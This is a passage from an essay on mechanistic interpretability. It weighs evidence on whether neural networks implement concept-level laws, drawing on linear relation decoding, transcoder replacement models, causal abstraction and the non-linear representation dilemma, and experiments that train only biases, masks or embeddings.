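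"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tests a linear formula for each of 47 relations, using only facts that the model already got right. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula and the full model agree on the first token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the language model GPT-J, it was above 60 per cent for almost half of the relations. It was much lower for others, such as the relation between companies and their chief executives, where the model knew the facts but no linear formula of this kind retrieved them reliably.

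In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, a more recent model. Faithfulness was 87.5 per cent for the capitals of countries and 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. They asked whether they could predict such differences without using the relation. They gave the model the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a subject in the gap, and used averaged Jacobians to turn the subject's activity into a ranking of possible tokens. They then looked up the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked about the relation.

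Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between this score and faithfulness was 0.74. The linear formula seems to work when the subject's representation already makes the answer prominent, as the representation of "France" presumably does for "Paris". Most people are not known for who their father is. When writing freely about each subject, the model mentioned the father's name for only 11 per cent of people, but the country for 96 per cent of cities.

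Some of the spread arises because the answers to some relations vary little. The formula did better than predicted on the gender of names, where only two answers are possible. It also did better on universities, where the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and the value of β from 36 combinations using the same subjects on which they report faithfulness, so their figures are probably somewhat too high.

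*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results, using a different test. In two language models, relations were linear in several cases, the best layer depended on the kind of question, and rewording the question had only a slight effect.

These results fit Smolensky's view better than either rival. The linear law fits some relations well and others poorly, and we can partly predict which from the network's state before it receives the relation. This is the kind of explanation he wanted from the lower level, though the law is narrower than his because each relation needs its own matrix.

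### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A more ambitious approach is to rewrite a large part of a network in terms of concepts. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) did this for an 18-layer language model by building a replacement model, in which more interpretable components called transcoders replace the feed-forward layers. A transcoder takes a feed-forward layer's input, expresses it through a large set of features of which only a few are active at once, and uses them to approximate the layer's output. Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature can also contribute to the output of later layers.

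The approximation is never perfect, so researchers add an error term. Suppose a layer with two units has the output (2.0, −1.0) and the transcoder gives (1.8, −0.7). The error term is then (0.2, −0.3). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used transcoders to study planning in language models, describes the whole procedure:

1. Run the original model on a prompt and calculate the error term for every feed-forward layer.
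2. Replace each of these layers with its transcoder plus its error term. The result is a local replacement model.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position in the text draws on earlier ones, and the numbers by which normalisation divides.
4. Work backwards from the output to calculate how much each active feature and error term contributed to it and to other features.

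The result is a graph of features joined by weighted connections. On a given prompt, the connections are linear, so features excite and inhibit one another much as Smolensky said concepts do. But the attention patterns depend on the prompt, and the connection weights generally change with them, whereas Smolensky's matrix P⁻¹WP was the same for every input.

With the error terms in place, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This would be true however bad the transcoders were, because even if every feature were zero, the error terms would supply the layers' entire outputs. On a different prompt the old error terms are wrong, so the outputs no longer match exactly. A better test of fit is how much of the computation passes through the features.

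Two common scores, the replacement score and completeness, measure how closely a concept-level description fits a network. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines both for graphs with grouped features. The replacement score is the share of the influence from input to output that flows through the features. Completeness is the share of incoming connections that start at features, weighted by each connection's influence on the output. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and describes these results as in line with those of earlier closed-source transcoders. Its features explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activity they approximate.

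The two scores can differ because small losses build up along a path. As a rough illustration, if 95 per cent of the influence comes from features at each of four successive steps, only 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, runs through features all the way. The remaining fifth or so lies outside the concept-level account, even on prompts for which the complete graph is exact. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says that such graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

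*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward layers of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders, without adding error terms to correct their output. Attention and normalisation were left unchanged. In a visual comparison for ten prompts, the images kept the original model's overall composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This roughly matches Smolensky's description of concept-level laws, which capture the coarse structure of the process but lose the detail.

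For language models, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares the most likely next token before and after replacement. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, the two agreed 98.7 per cent of the time. Exact error terms would guarantee complete agreement, so this figure presumably describes a replacement model without them. The test covered a narrow range of inputs, with 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task. Two models can also agree on the top token but assign it different probabilities or compute it differently. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that match only a model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps.

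*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) measures how closely its replacements for the network's layers reproduce the original internal activity. It covers attention layers, which most of this work leaves out, as well as feed-forward ones. On a random sample of data, the average size of the error was less than 0.3 times the average size of the original output in every layer. The replacements explained more than 60 per cent of the variance, so they may miss up to two fifths of it in the worst layers.

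These figures are a problem for eliminativism if it predicts large errors everywhere and if the features deserve to count as concepts. They don't fit the implementation view much better, because the features leave a substantial remainder, which disappears only when researchers add it back by hand.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

All of these figures depend on the inputs that researchers chose. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied what happens when the inputs change. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks including code completion and recognizing balanced brackets ("([])" is balanced and "([)]" is not). They then simplified the networks' internal representations, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which activity varies most, or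 by sorting the representations into clusters. They compared each simplified model with the original on data like the training data and on data that systematically differed from it.

The simplified models consistently matched the original network more closely on the familiar kind of data than on new data. In some cases the network handled the new data and the simplified model failed. In others the simplified model did better, which is just as much an error if the aim is to describe the network. A correct rule for brackets can still be an inaccurate description of a network that only roughly follows it.

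One reason for such failures is that the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that matter. Suppose a network records an easy feature as +3 or −3 along one direction and an unrelated hard feature as +1 or −1 along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so a simplified model that keeps only the first direction explains 90 per cent of the variance but omits the hard feature. If the hard feature rarely affects the answer in familiar data, nobody will notice the omission until the data change.

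*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports on a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variation, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four.

Explained variance can also understate how well a description fits, since what Zhang and McCoy's bindings missed hardly affected the output. The transcoders explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, but their error could therefore still be either serious or trivial. We can find out which only by testing behaviour, including on unfamiliar inputs.

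Smolensky's view predicts that errors grow outside familiar conditions. But his comparison with physics also requires a way to calculate the error in advance, as physicists can. Friedman and colleagues had to run both models on the new data to find it.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

An algorithm can also describe a network exactly on some inputs but have a high error rate overall. Suppose we test an algorithm on inputs A, B, C and D by swapping internal states between every pair. If all swaps among A, B and C succeed but every swap with D fails, three of the six pairs succeed, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 50 per cent. The algorithm is exact for three quarters of the inputs, but the accuracy figure alone makes it look like a poor approximation.

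Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. Distributed alignment search showed that the network represents the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, no single algorithm with an intermediate step fitted the network exactly. An algorithm that adds the first two numbers before the third fitted better than those that use other orders, probably because a model of this kind has access to the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second.

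The researchers therefore combined several algorithms and assigned each to the inputs where it works. They recorded which pairs of inputs passed the swap test for each algorithm, then looked for a large group of inputs on which one algorithm reached a chosen accuracy. They set that group aside and repeated the search on the rest. They assigned any remaining inputs to a trivial model that computes the answer in one step, which is always right because it makes no claim about what happens inside the network. The share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms measures how much the combined description explains.

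They also applied the method to layer 10 of a network that evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The network had 64 possible inputs. When they required 100 per cent accuracy, each algorithm in one group covered at most half of the inputs, and a combination covered 75 per cent. Another combination covered 88 per cent, although each of its members covered less than half. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80 per cent, every algorithm covered all the inputs by itself. The method therefore can't distinguish between these algorithms at 80 per cent accuracy, even though some describe different ways of solving the problem.

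An exact description of 88 per cent of the inputs is better than we would expect on the approximate view, and it suggests that a network can implement an algorithm within a limited domain. But the search identifies that domain by choosing inputs on which the algorithm succeeds, so the condition for the law is just a list of about 56 logical expressions. From the list alone, we can't predict whether the algorithm will hold for an input that isn't on it. We could if the expressions had something in common that we could recognise beforehand.

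## When a match between two levels is too easy to find

An analyst can raise an algorithm's score without learning anything new about the network by keeping only the inputs on which the algorithm succeeds. Choosing the alignment map gives the analyst even more freedom, because the map assigns the network's states to values of the algorithm's variables. A flexible enough map can produce a match by itself.

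As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple definitions of running a program are trivial. If an object's successive states only have to be paired with the program's, almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that a program's state has several parts, and that the object needs corresponding parts that affect one another in the same way. Causal abstraction seems to meet this requirement because it compares the effects of interventions, but it too becomes trivial if we put no limits on the map between levels.

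### A map that does all the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an exact description of every network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
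- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that makes the network produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

An invented example shows how the proof works. A network reports whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are equal. We hypothesize that it copies the first digit into a variable A and then compares A with the second digit. We number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4.

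1. Give each hidden state two new coordinates, both equal to the number of its input, so that 01 becomes (2, 2) and 10 becomes (3, 3). This works because no two inputs share a hidden state.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for A. Anyone who knows the number of the input also knows its first digit.
3. Take 01 as the base and 10 as the source, and swap in the source's value of A. The result is (3, 2), which no input produces, so we can still choose which hidden state it refers to.
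4. Work out what the algorithm predicts. The first digit is now 1, from the source, and the second is 1, from the base, so the answer should be "equal". Choose any unused hidden state for which the network reports "equal", and let (3, 2) refer to it.
5. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs.

The network now passes all 16 swaps. In the full proof, the codes are real numbers and the construction proceeds layer by layer. There are always enough unused hidden states, because if one state produces a given output, so does every state in some region around it.

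These steps don't depend on how the network compares digits. The network only has to distinguish the inputs and be able to produce each answer. We did the rest in step 4 by running the algorithm ourselves and writing its answers into the map.

The theorem's last assumption is that the algorithm gives the same outputs as the network, so the theorem is narrower than the mapping of any network to any algorithm described in the paper's abstract. But researchers use swaps to choose between algorithms with the same outputs, and the theorem still undermines that use.

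The theorem also does not show that anyone could find such a map from a limited set of examples, or that the map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the construction an extreme form of overfitting. Some of the theorem's assumptions can fail. A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can merge two inputs, although Sutter and colleagues prove that inputs to transformers with random weights almost surely stay distinct if one ignores rounding. A language model with a very large vocabulary may have tokens that it can never rank first. The theorem does not apply to linear maps.

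A map can cause trouble even if it isn't a huge lookup table. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the four-digit task, in which the algorithm checks whether each pair of digits is equal and then compares the two results. In the example circuit, unit D checks the first pair, and unit E works out the final answer directly from all four digits. The output copies E, and no unit checks the second pair. But if we define "the second pair is equal" as "D and E agree", then the step-by-step algorithm describes the circuit exactly. If a child solved the task this way, we might well hesitate to say that she had compared the second pair.

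### Untrained networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a search can find such maps in practice. They compared maps that assign single units to each variable, linear maps of the kind used in distributed alignment search, and nonlinear maps. For the nonlinear maps, they trained a reversible network, whose input can always be recovered from its output, so that they could convert the result of a swap back into activities of the original network.

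Their first task was the four-digit task with each digit replaced by a list of four real numbers. Real numbers can't be listed one by one, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. They trained small networks with three layers of 16 units, which solved the task almost perfectly. The interchange intervention accuracy of the step-by-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. Only an analyst using linear maps would conclude that the two checks happen early in the network.

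The search was repeated on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex map still reached over 80 per cent accuracy in its best run out of five. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, since the task has only two answers.

None of the maps tried worked well for one algorithm, which copies the first of the four lists and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks, because the first list does seem to be present in the activity. Geiger and colleagues write that reversible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees, but that is true only of this algorithm.

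The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Given a text in which Ann and Bob find a coin and Bob gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm chooses the name using one intermediate variable, which records whether the names in the text come in the order Ann, Bob, Ann or Ann, Bob, Bob.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. These matches were even better than those for the fully trained versions of the two smallest models. The map can learn which of an untrained model's hidden states produce "Ann" and map the swapped activity to them, even though the model can't output the right name on its own.

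The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even before that step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Training therefore seems to make the algorithm's variable easier to read from the activity, which the theorem does not predict.

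Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps misses variables that a network stores in other ways, such as the onion code, but allowing any map makes the test meaningless. They know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers faced the same difficulty with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activity, and never resolved it.

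### Several algorithms for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that a single algorithm can align with different subspaces of it.

This happens even with linear maps. Suppose three hidden units hold the numbers a, b and c, and an output unit adds them all at once. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 5, 5, 8. To swap in the source's value of a + b, we change the first two activities so that they sum to 10, without changing their difference or c. This swap changes the activities along a single direction, which a rotation of the axes can isolate. The table shows the result for three algorithms.

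| Step the algorithm takes first | Value from the source | Activities after the swap | Output | Algorithm's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 10 | 4.5, 5.5, 3 | 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 13 | 1, 6, 7 | 14 | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| a + c | 13 | 5.5, 2, 7.5 | 15 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

All three algorithms pass, whichever numbers are used. But the network adds the three numbers in a single step, so it doesn't carry out the first step of any of the algorithms.

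How much this matters depends on what one wants from the higher level. Pérez-Reche separates the question of whether a simpler model can stand in for a more complex one from the question of identifiability, or what we can learn about the mechanism from the evidence. The three addition algorithms can all stand in for the network, but swaps in this layer can't identify one of them as its mechanism. This is awkward for the view that a network implements a particular algorithm. It is less awkward for Smolensky, who expected a network to have several higher-level descriptions. The ambiguity helps eliminativists, because a match that many algorithms can achieve is poor evidence that the network contains any one algorithm's variables.

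### Comparing with untrained networks

An obvious control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much better the trained one does. On the task with names, the eight-layer map scores no better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so its perfect score is not evidence of a match. Linear maps score clearly better on the trained network. The same control weakens the results on the equality task, where an untrained network already reaches over 80 per cent with the most complex map.

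This control is easy to run, and a high score is hard to interpret without it. But an untrained network usually keeps its inputs distinct, so its activity contains everything the algorithm needs, and a powerful map can use it. A lower score after training also doesn't show that a network lost the algorithm. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training even though they had never learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the models' activity becomes concentrated in a few directions, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

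We also can't use the control to choose between algorithms. If we replaced the output unit's weights in the addition example with random ones, all three algorithms would generally fail, so all three would show the same large improvement after training.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They are willing to accept even the widest class, contrived maps included, because any map that passes the test shows how to control the network. But they argue that a true claim of implementation can still explain very little. For them, a good explanation helps us predict what a system will do in situations we haven't observed, or after it has learned more.

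They return to the child comparing pairs. If she really checks each pair and then compares the results, she should be able to handle pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the algorithm describes at most what she does with the original pictures. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues on language models, in which locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the task changed in some incidental way, such as giving a price in Turkish lira.

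The lookup table for two digits fails this standard completely. If we allowed a third digit value, the old table would not help us work out the algorithm's answers for the new combinations or find hidden states for them. The map gives us full control of the network, but only if we already know the algorithm's answer for every input.

Testing a map on held-back examples, as is usual, may not expose a match that was too easy to find, because those examples can be too similar to the training ones. Sutter and colleagues measured their 100 per cent accuracy on sentences that the map hadn't seen in training. But when they trained and tested the map on different sets of names, its accuracy was low, as we would expect if it had mainly learned which hidden states produce which names.

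Some of the evidence for symbol structure in language models already meets the stricter standard. For instance, McCoy and colleagues' bindings worked for "scientist" as a subject, although the researchers had fitted them only to sentences with the word in other positions. A lookup table of whole sentences could not have done this.

A description that fails on new inputs may still be accurate within a limited domain. A network may follow an algorithm there and do something else outside it, as Pîslar and colleagues found for logical expressions. To tell this apart from overfitting, we would have to state the domain before testing.

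### Treating equivalent interpretations as one

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation instead of asking which algorithm a network implements. One can try to answer their question without knowing what the interpretation is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

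Their test, called Congruity, works as follows:

1. For each network, make variants by altering components that don't matter for the task. The variants should keep the same interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear function can turn the activity of one network into that of another, and use the error as a distance.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant or to the other network, and repeat this many times.

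If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. For example, if the variants are closer in 110 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.9, and if they are closer in 190, it is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first used networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 different transformers. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count. Transformers built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between transformers built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between those built from sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

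Sun and Toneva then turned to the task with names, where earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models rely on different components. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than this, and they aren't sure why.

These results give some support to Fodor's idea that quite different systems can share higher-level laws. But the test doesn't remove the ambiguity in the addition example. A network that merges a and b into a single unit before adding c can implement the algorithm that starts with a + b, but not the one that starts with b + c. Under Sun and Toneva's definition, the two algorithms are therefore different interpretations, even though the original network fits both.

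The approach also depends on limiting the choice of maps. Sun and Toneva point out, citing the theorem, that if every map is permitted, every network implements a sufficiently uninformative interpretation. Their own distance uses linear functions, partly because these are easy to compute. They suggest that more complicated representations may need a broader measure, which again raises the question of how broad it may be.

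### Why the map should be linear

Linear maps exclude the worst cases. A rotation can't act as a lookup table, and it can't recover the missing check in the circuit with units D and E. After a swap along a rotated axis, the value of E would be the sum of one number from the base and one from the source, and such a sum can't show whether two values agree. But excluding unwelcome cases is not by itself a reason to think networks store their variables linearly.

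Smolensky's argument suggests a better reason to limit the analyst to linear maps. A quasi-linear unit responds to the previous layer only through a weighted sum, so with suitable weights it can read, in one step, a variable that lies along a direction in that layer. If the network stores the variable in some other way, it has to do nonlinear computation before a unit can use the variable. A linear map does no more than a unit does before its nonlinear step, so the network has to do any further computation that the match requires. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar idea from neuroscience, where researchers often assume that a later system can easily use information that is linearly readable.

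This use of linear summation assumes less than Smolensky's, which also required the nonlinear step to cause little distortion. The argument here uses linear summation only to identify which variables the next layer can easily read, and this works whatever nonlinear function follows.

The argument applies best to the feed-forward layers of a transformer, because attention also multiplies activities by one another. The quantities that attention multiplies are still weighted sums, however. The argument also covers only what a network can read in one step. A network with several steps left can decode a nonlinear code, as the recurrent networks with the onion code do.

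A linear match can also mislead. Choosing a single direction in a layer of 1,000 units requires fitting 999 numbers, which makes overfitting easy. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing activity along a direction can alter the output by activating a parallel pathway that the network doesn't normally use for the variable. Other researchers replied that such cases may result from particular ways of evaluating the method.

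Linear summation is a good reason to try linear maps first, and to trust a linear match more than an equally accurate nonlinear one. We don't know how much more to trust it, because nobody has worked out how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. When only a nonlinear map can recover a variable, most of the evidence has to come from comparisons with untrained networks and tests on genuinely new inputs.

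## Which parameters hold what a network has learned about its task

Smolensky held that a quasi-linear network's problem-specific knowledge is in its combination weights, and that learning generally changes only those weights. Researchers test this by freezing most of the parameters in a randomly initialized network and training only one kind. Because the frozen parameters are random, they contain no information about the task, so anything the network learns must be in the parameters that were trained.

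Such an experiment shows what a kind of parameter can hold, but after ordinary training, when all the parameters change together, the knowledge might be somewhere else. Still, a network that learned well without any change to its weighted sums would be a counterexample to both premises.

A unit with two inputs computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where f is its fixed nonlinear function and b is its bias. Smolensky equated the combination weights with "the linear part of the dynamical equations", which can include everything inside the brackets, since one can treat a bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. Suppose the weights and bias are frozen at w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = −0.3 and b = 0. The table shows what happens if training can change only one other thing.

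| What training can change | Example of a learned value | What the unit passes to f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a scale for the whole sum | 2 | 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ |
| a shift or bias | 0.5 | 0.4x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.5 |
| a mask that keeps or drops each weight | drop the second | 0.4x₁ |

In every row, the unit still computes a weighted sum, and f stays the same. Knowledge stored in scales, biases or masks is therefore in the linear part, even though no individual weight has been adjusted. These cases broaden Smolensky's first premise but do not refute it.

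### Output weights, scales and shifts

Most of the experiments date from before 2025 and used networks that are small by present standards. The oldest approach trains only the output weights. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos recount in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) that the perceptron of the 1960s learned a weighted sum of random features of its input. Reservoir computing later trained only the output weights of a randomly connected recurrent network.

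Output weights are the clearest example of combination weights, but training them alone often achieves little. Frankle and colleagues trained only the output weights, about two million of them, in ResNet-200, a deep image-recognition network, and froze the rest at their random initial values. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the right class was among the network's top five guesses for only 2.7 per cent of the photographs. A weighted sum can't help much if the random layers before it don't produce the right quantities.

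They then trained only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a feature's average and divides by its spread, then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In these networks, these steps come before the nonlinear function, so they belong to the linear part. ResNet-200 reached 32 per cent on the same measure, although the scales and shifts make up less than 0.3 per cent of its parameters. When they also trained the output weights, it reached 57 per cent.

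On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, a network with 110 layers classified 93.3 per cent of images correctly after full training. When only its 8,300 scales and shifts were trained, it reached 69.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network with 866 layers, which has more random features available, reached 82 per cent when trained in the same restricted way.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether training only each channel's scale and shift works just because it leaves thousands of parameters trainable. They instead trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel (a feature that the network computes across the image), and the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56 per cent. Changing a scale affects a whole feature, whereas changing one weight among many may barely alter it. Training the scales and shifts also brought the scales of between a quarter and a half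 of the channels close to zero, which switched those features off.

### One set of weights for seven tasks

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, went further and trained only the biases of the hidden units. They proved that, with enough hidden units, a network with random frozen weights can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The probability of success can be as close to 1 as one likes. In outline, the proof goes like this:

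1. By older theorems, some network with suitable weights and biases approximates the function.
2. Draw a far wider network at random. If it is wide enough, it almost certainly contains a close copy of every unit in the first network, including the weights into and out of that unit.
3. Use the biases to switch off all the other units. If f(s) = max(0, s), a unit with a sufficiently low bias always outputs zero.

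The proof requires far more units than the network seems to need in practice. In one experiment, Williams and colleagues used a network with 32,000 hidden units on seven image tasks, including handwritten digits, clothing and characters from several scripts. They used the same random weights for every task and trained a separate set of biases for each. The network did about as well as a fully trained one of the same size on most of the tasks, and was significantly worse only on Japanese characters. It had 32,000 trained parameters per task, compared with about 25 million for the fully trained network.

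An invented example shows how biases can do so much. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, and let a network with two hidden units compute

y = max(0, x + b₁) + max(0, −x + b₂).

With biases of 0 and −5, the second unit is always off and y = x. With biases of −5 and 1, the first unit is always off and y = 1 − x. The weights are the same in both cases, but the output rises with x in the first and falls in the second.

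Without the nonlinear function, the output is x + b₁ − x + b₂ = b₁ + b₂, which does not depend on x whatever the biases are. So although biases belong to the linear part of the formula, they can select between functions only because the units are nonlinear.

This counts against Smolensky's conclusion, even if his premise is true. The weights in his concept-level law are given by P⁻¹WP, where W contains the unit-level weights and P contains the patterns for the concepts. In the seven-task network, W never changes. If we also keep the same patterns, the connections between concepts are the same for clothing as for handwritten digits, so those connections can't explain the difference between the tasks.

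Williams and colleagues studied a recurrent network that learned to produce a cosine wave through changes to its biases, while its random weights stayed fixed. They examined its effective connectivity, in which each weight is multiplied by the current slope of the receiving unit's nonlinear function. The learned biases changed these slopes, which gave the effective connections the pattern needed for an oscillation. A concept-level law based on effective connections could capture this change, but it would hold only near a particular state of the network.

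### Choosing which random weights to keep

With a mask, training only decides which weights to use. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every random weight a score and used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Training raises a weight's score if the weight's contribution would move the receiving unit's sum in a direction that reduces the error. It also updates the scores of unused weights, so those weights can be selected later. The weights and the parameters of the normalisation layers never change.

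The table gives results on ImageNet, measured by the share of photographs for which the network's first guess was correct.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained normally | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, 30% of weights kept, random sizes and signs | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50, 30% of weights kept, random signs only | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

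In the last row, all the weights in a layer have the same size and random signs. Training only determines whether each weight is kept or set to zero. This is a crude way to set combination weights, but the resulting network performs as well as a trained network with about as many weights as were kept, though not as well as the same large network after normal training.

Masks work partly because there are so many to choose from. There are 252 ways to keep five of ten weights, but only ten ways to keep nine. Accordingly, the best results on CIFAR-10 came from keeping 30 to 70 per cent of the weights.

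### Finding inputs that suit a random transformer

In a transformer, the embedding layer gives each token and each position in the text a starting list of numbers. The output layer turns the final activity into scores for the possible next tokens. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained these outer layers and kept the layers between them frozen at their random initial values. The table shows the median accuracy of ten two-layer transformers with 1,024 units per layer.

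| Task | Only the output layer trained | Embedding and output layers trained | Everything trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 199 | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| find the value that followed a given marker | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| add two ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| recognise balanced brackets | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The first result in the table is no better than guessing, although the network with only its output layer trained had learned 47.9 per cent of its training problems. It had memorised some of the answers without learning to calculate remainders.

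An embedding is a weight in Smolensky's sense, because we can think of each token as an input unit that is either on or off. But we can also see training an embedding as changing the patterns that stand for tokens while the hidden weights stay fixed. In P⁻¹WP, it then changes P rather than W.

In the earlier example with two linear units, we can change the law between the concepts without changing the weights between the units. The concepts had the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), and neither affected the other. If we give them the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, each passes 0.2 of its strength to the other, just as the units do.

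Zhong and Andreas found that training concentrated the activity of the random transformers in a few directions in which the layers already performed the required computation. Ten directions accounted for between 21 and 86 per cent of the variation in activity on the four tasks, while the ten most variable single units accounted for at most 5 per cent. Random transformers with only 16 units per layer had few directions available, and their accuracy on remainders fell to 1.3 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for fully trained networks of that size.

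Training a network while leaving its hidden layers random works much less well for arbitrary facts. In one test, transformers had to memorise random associations between pairs of numbers and a third number. Fully trained transformers learned 80.5 per cent of them, but those with random hidden layers learned only 4.5 per cent. Having fewer trainable parameters doesn't fully explain this gap, because the transformers with random hidden layers also stored less per trained parameter (0.4 bits, compared with 2.9 for the fully trained ones).

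A network can therefore use untrained weights for part of its procedure, but it must store arbitrary facts in trained parameters. Zhong and Andreas point out that this makes it risky to infer what a network has learned from its weights alone. The mechanism may have existed before training, and training may only have produced inputs that use it.

### Learning the nonlinear functions

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are a more serious exception to the premises. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced each weight with its own learned nonlinear function of one variable, φ. The receiving unit only adds up the results.

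Training can't adjust a function directly, so each φ consists of simpler pieces. *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) gives the formula as

φ(x) = w_b b(x) + w_s(c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …).

Here b is a fixed curve, the functions B₁, B₂, … are fixed bumps at different values of x, and training adjusts the numbers w and c. Suppose three triangular bumps peak at x = 0, 1 and 2, and each falls to zero at its neighbours' peaks. If we ignore b and set w_s to 1, the coefficients 0, 1 and 2 give the straight line φ(x) = x. The coefficients 0, 1 and 0 give a function that rises until x = 1 and then falls. Changing the third coefficient turns a straight line into a peak, which no single weight in an ordinary network could do.

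Such a network learns the shape of its nonlinear functions, contrary to Smolensky's premise. Treating each value B₁(x), B₂(x) and so on as the activity of an extra unit might rescue the premise, because the coefficients would then be combination weights. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) notes that many later versions use other fixed functions in place of these bumps. The same approach would work for them.

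But this defense leaves the premise with almost no content. A weighted sum of enough fixed functions can approximate nearly any learned one, so if we may choose the units afterwards, a critic could hardly ever find a counterexample. The defense also doesn't help Smolensky's derivation, because the fixed functions apply to each original unit separately, so changing from units to concepts distorts them just as it distorts tanh.

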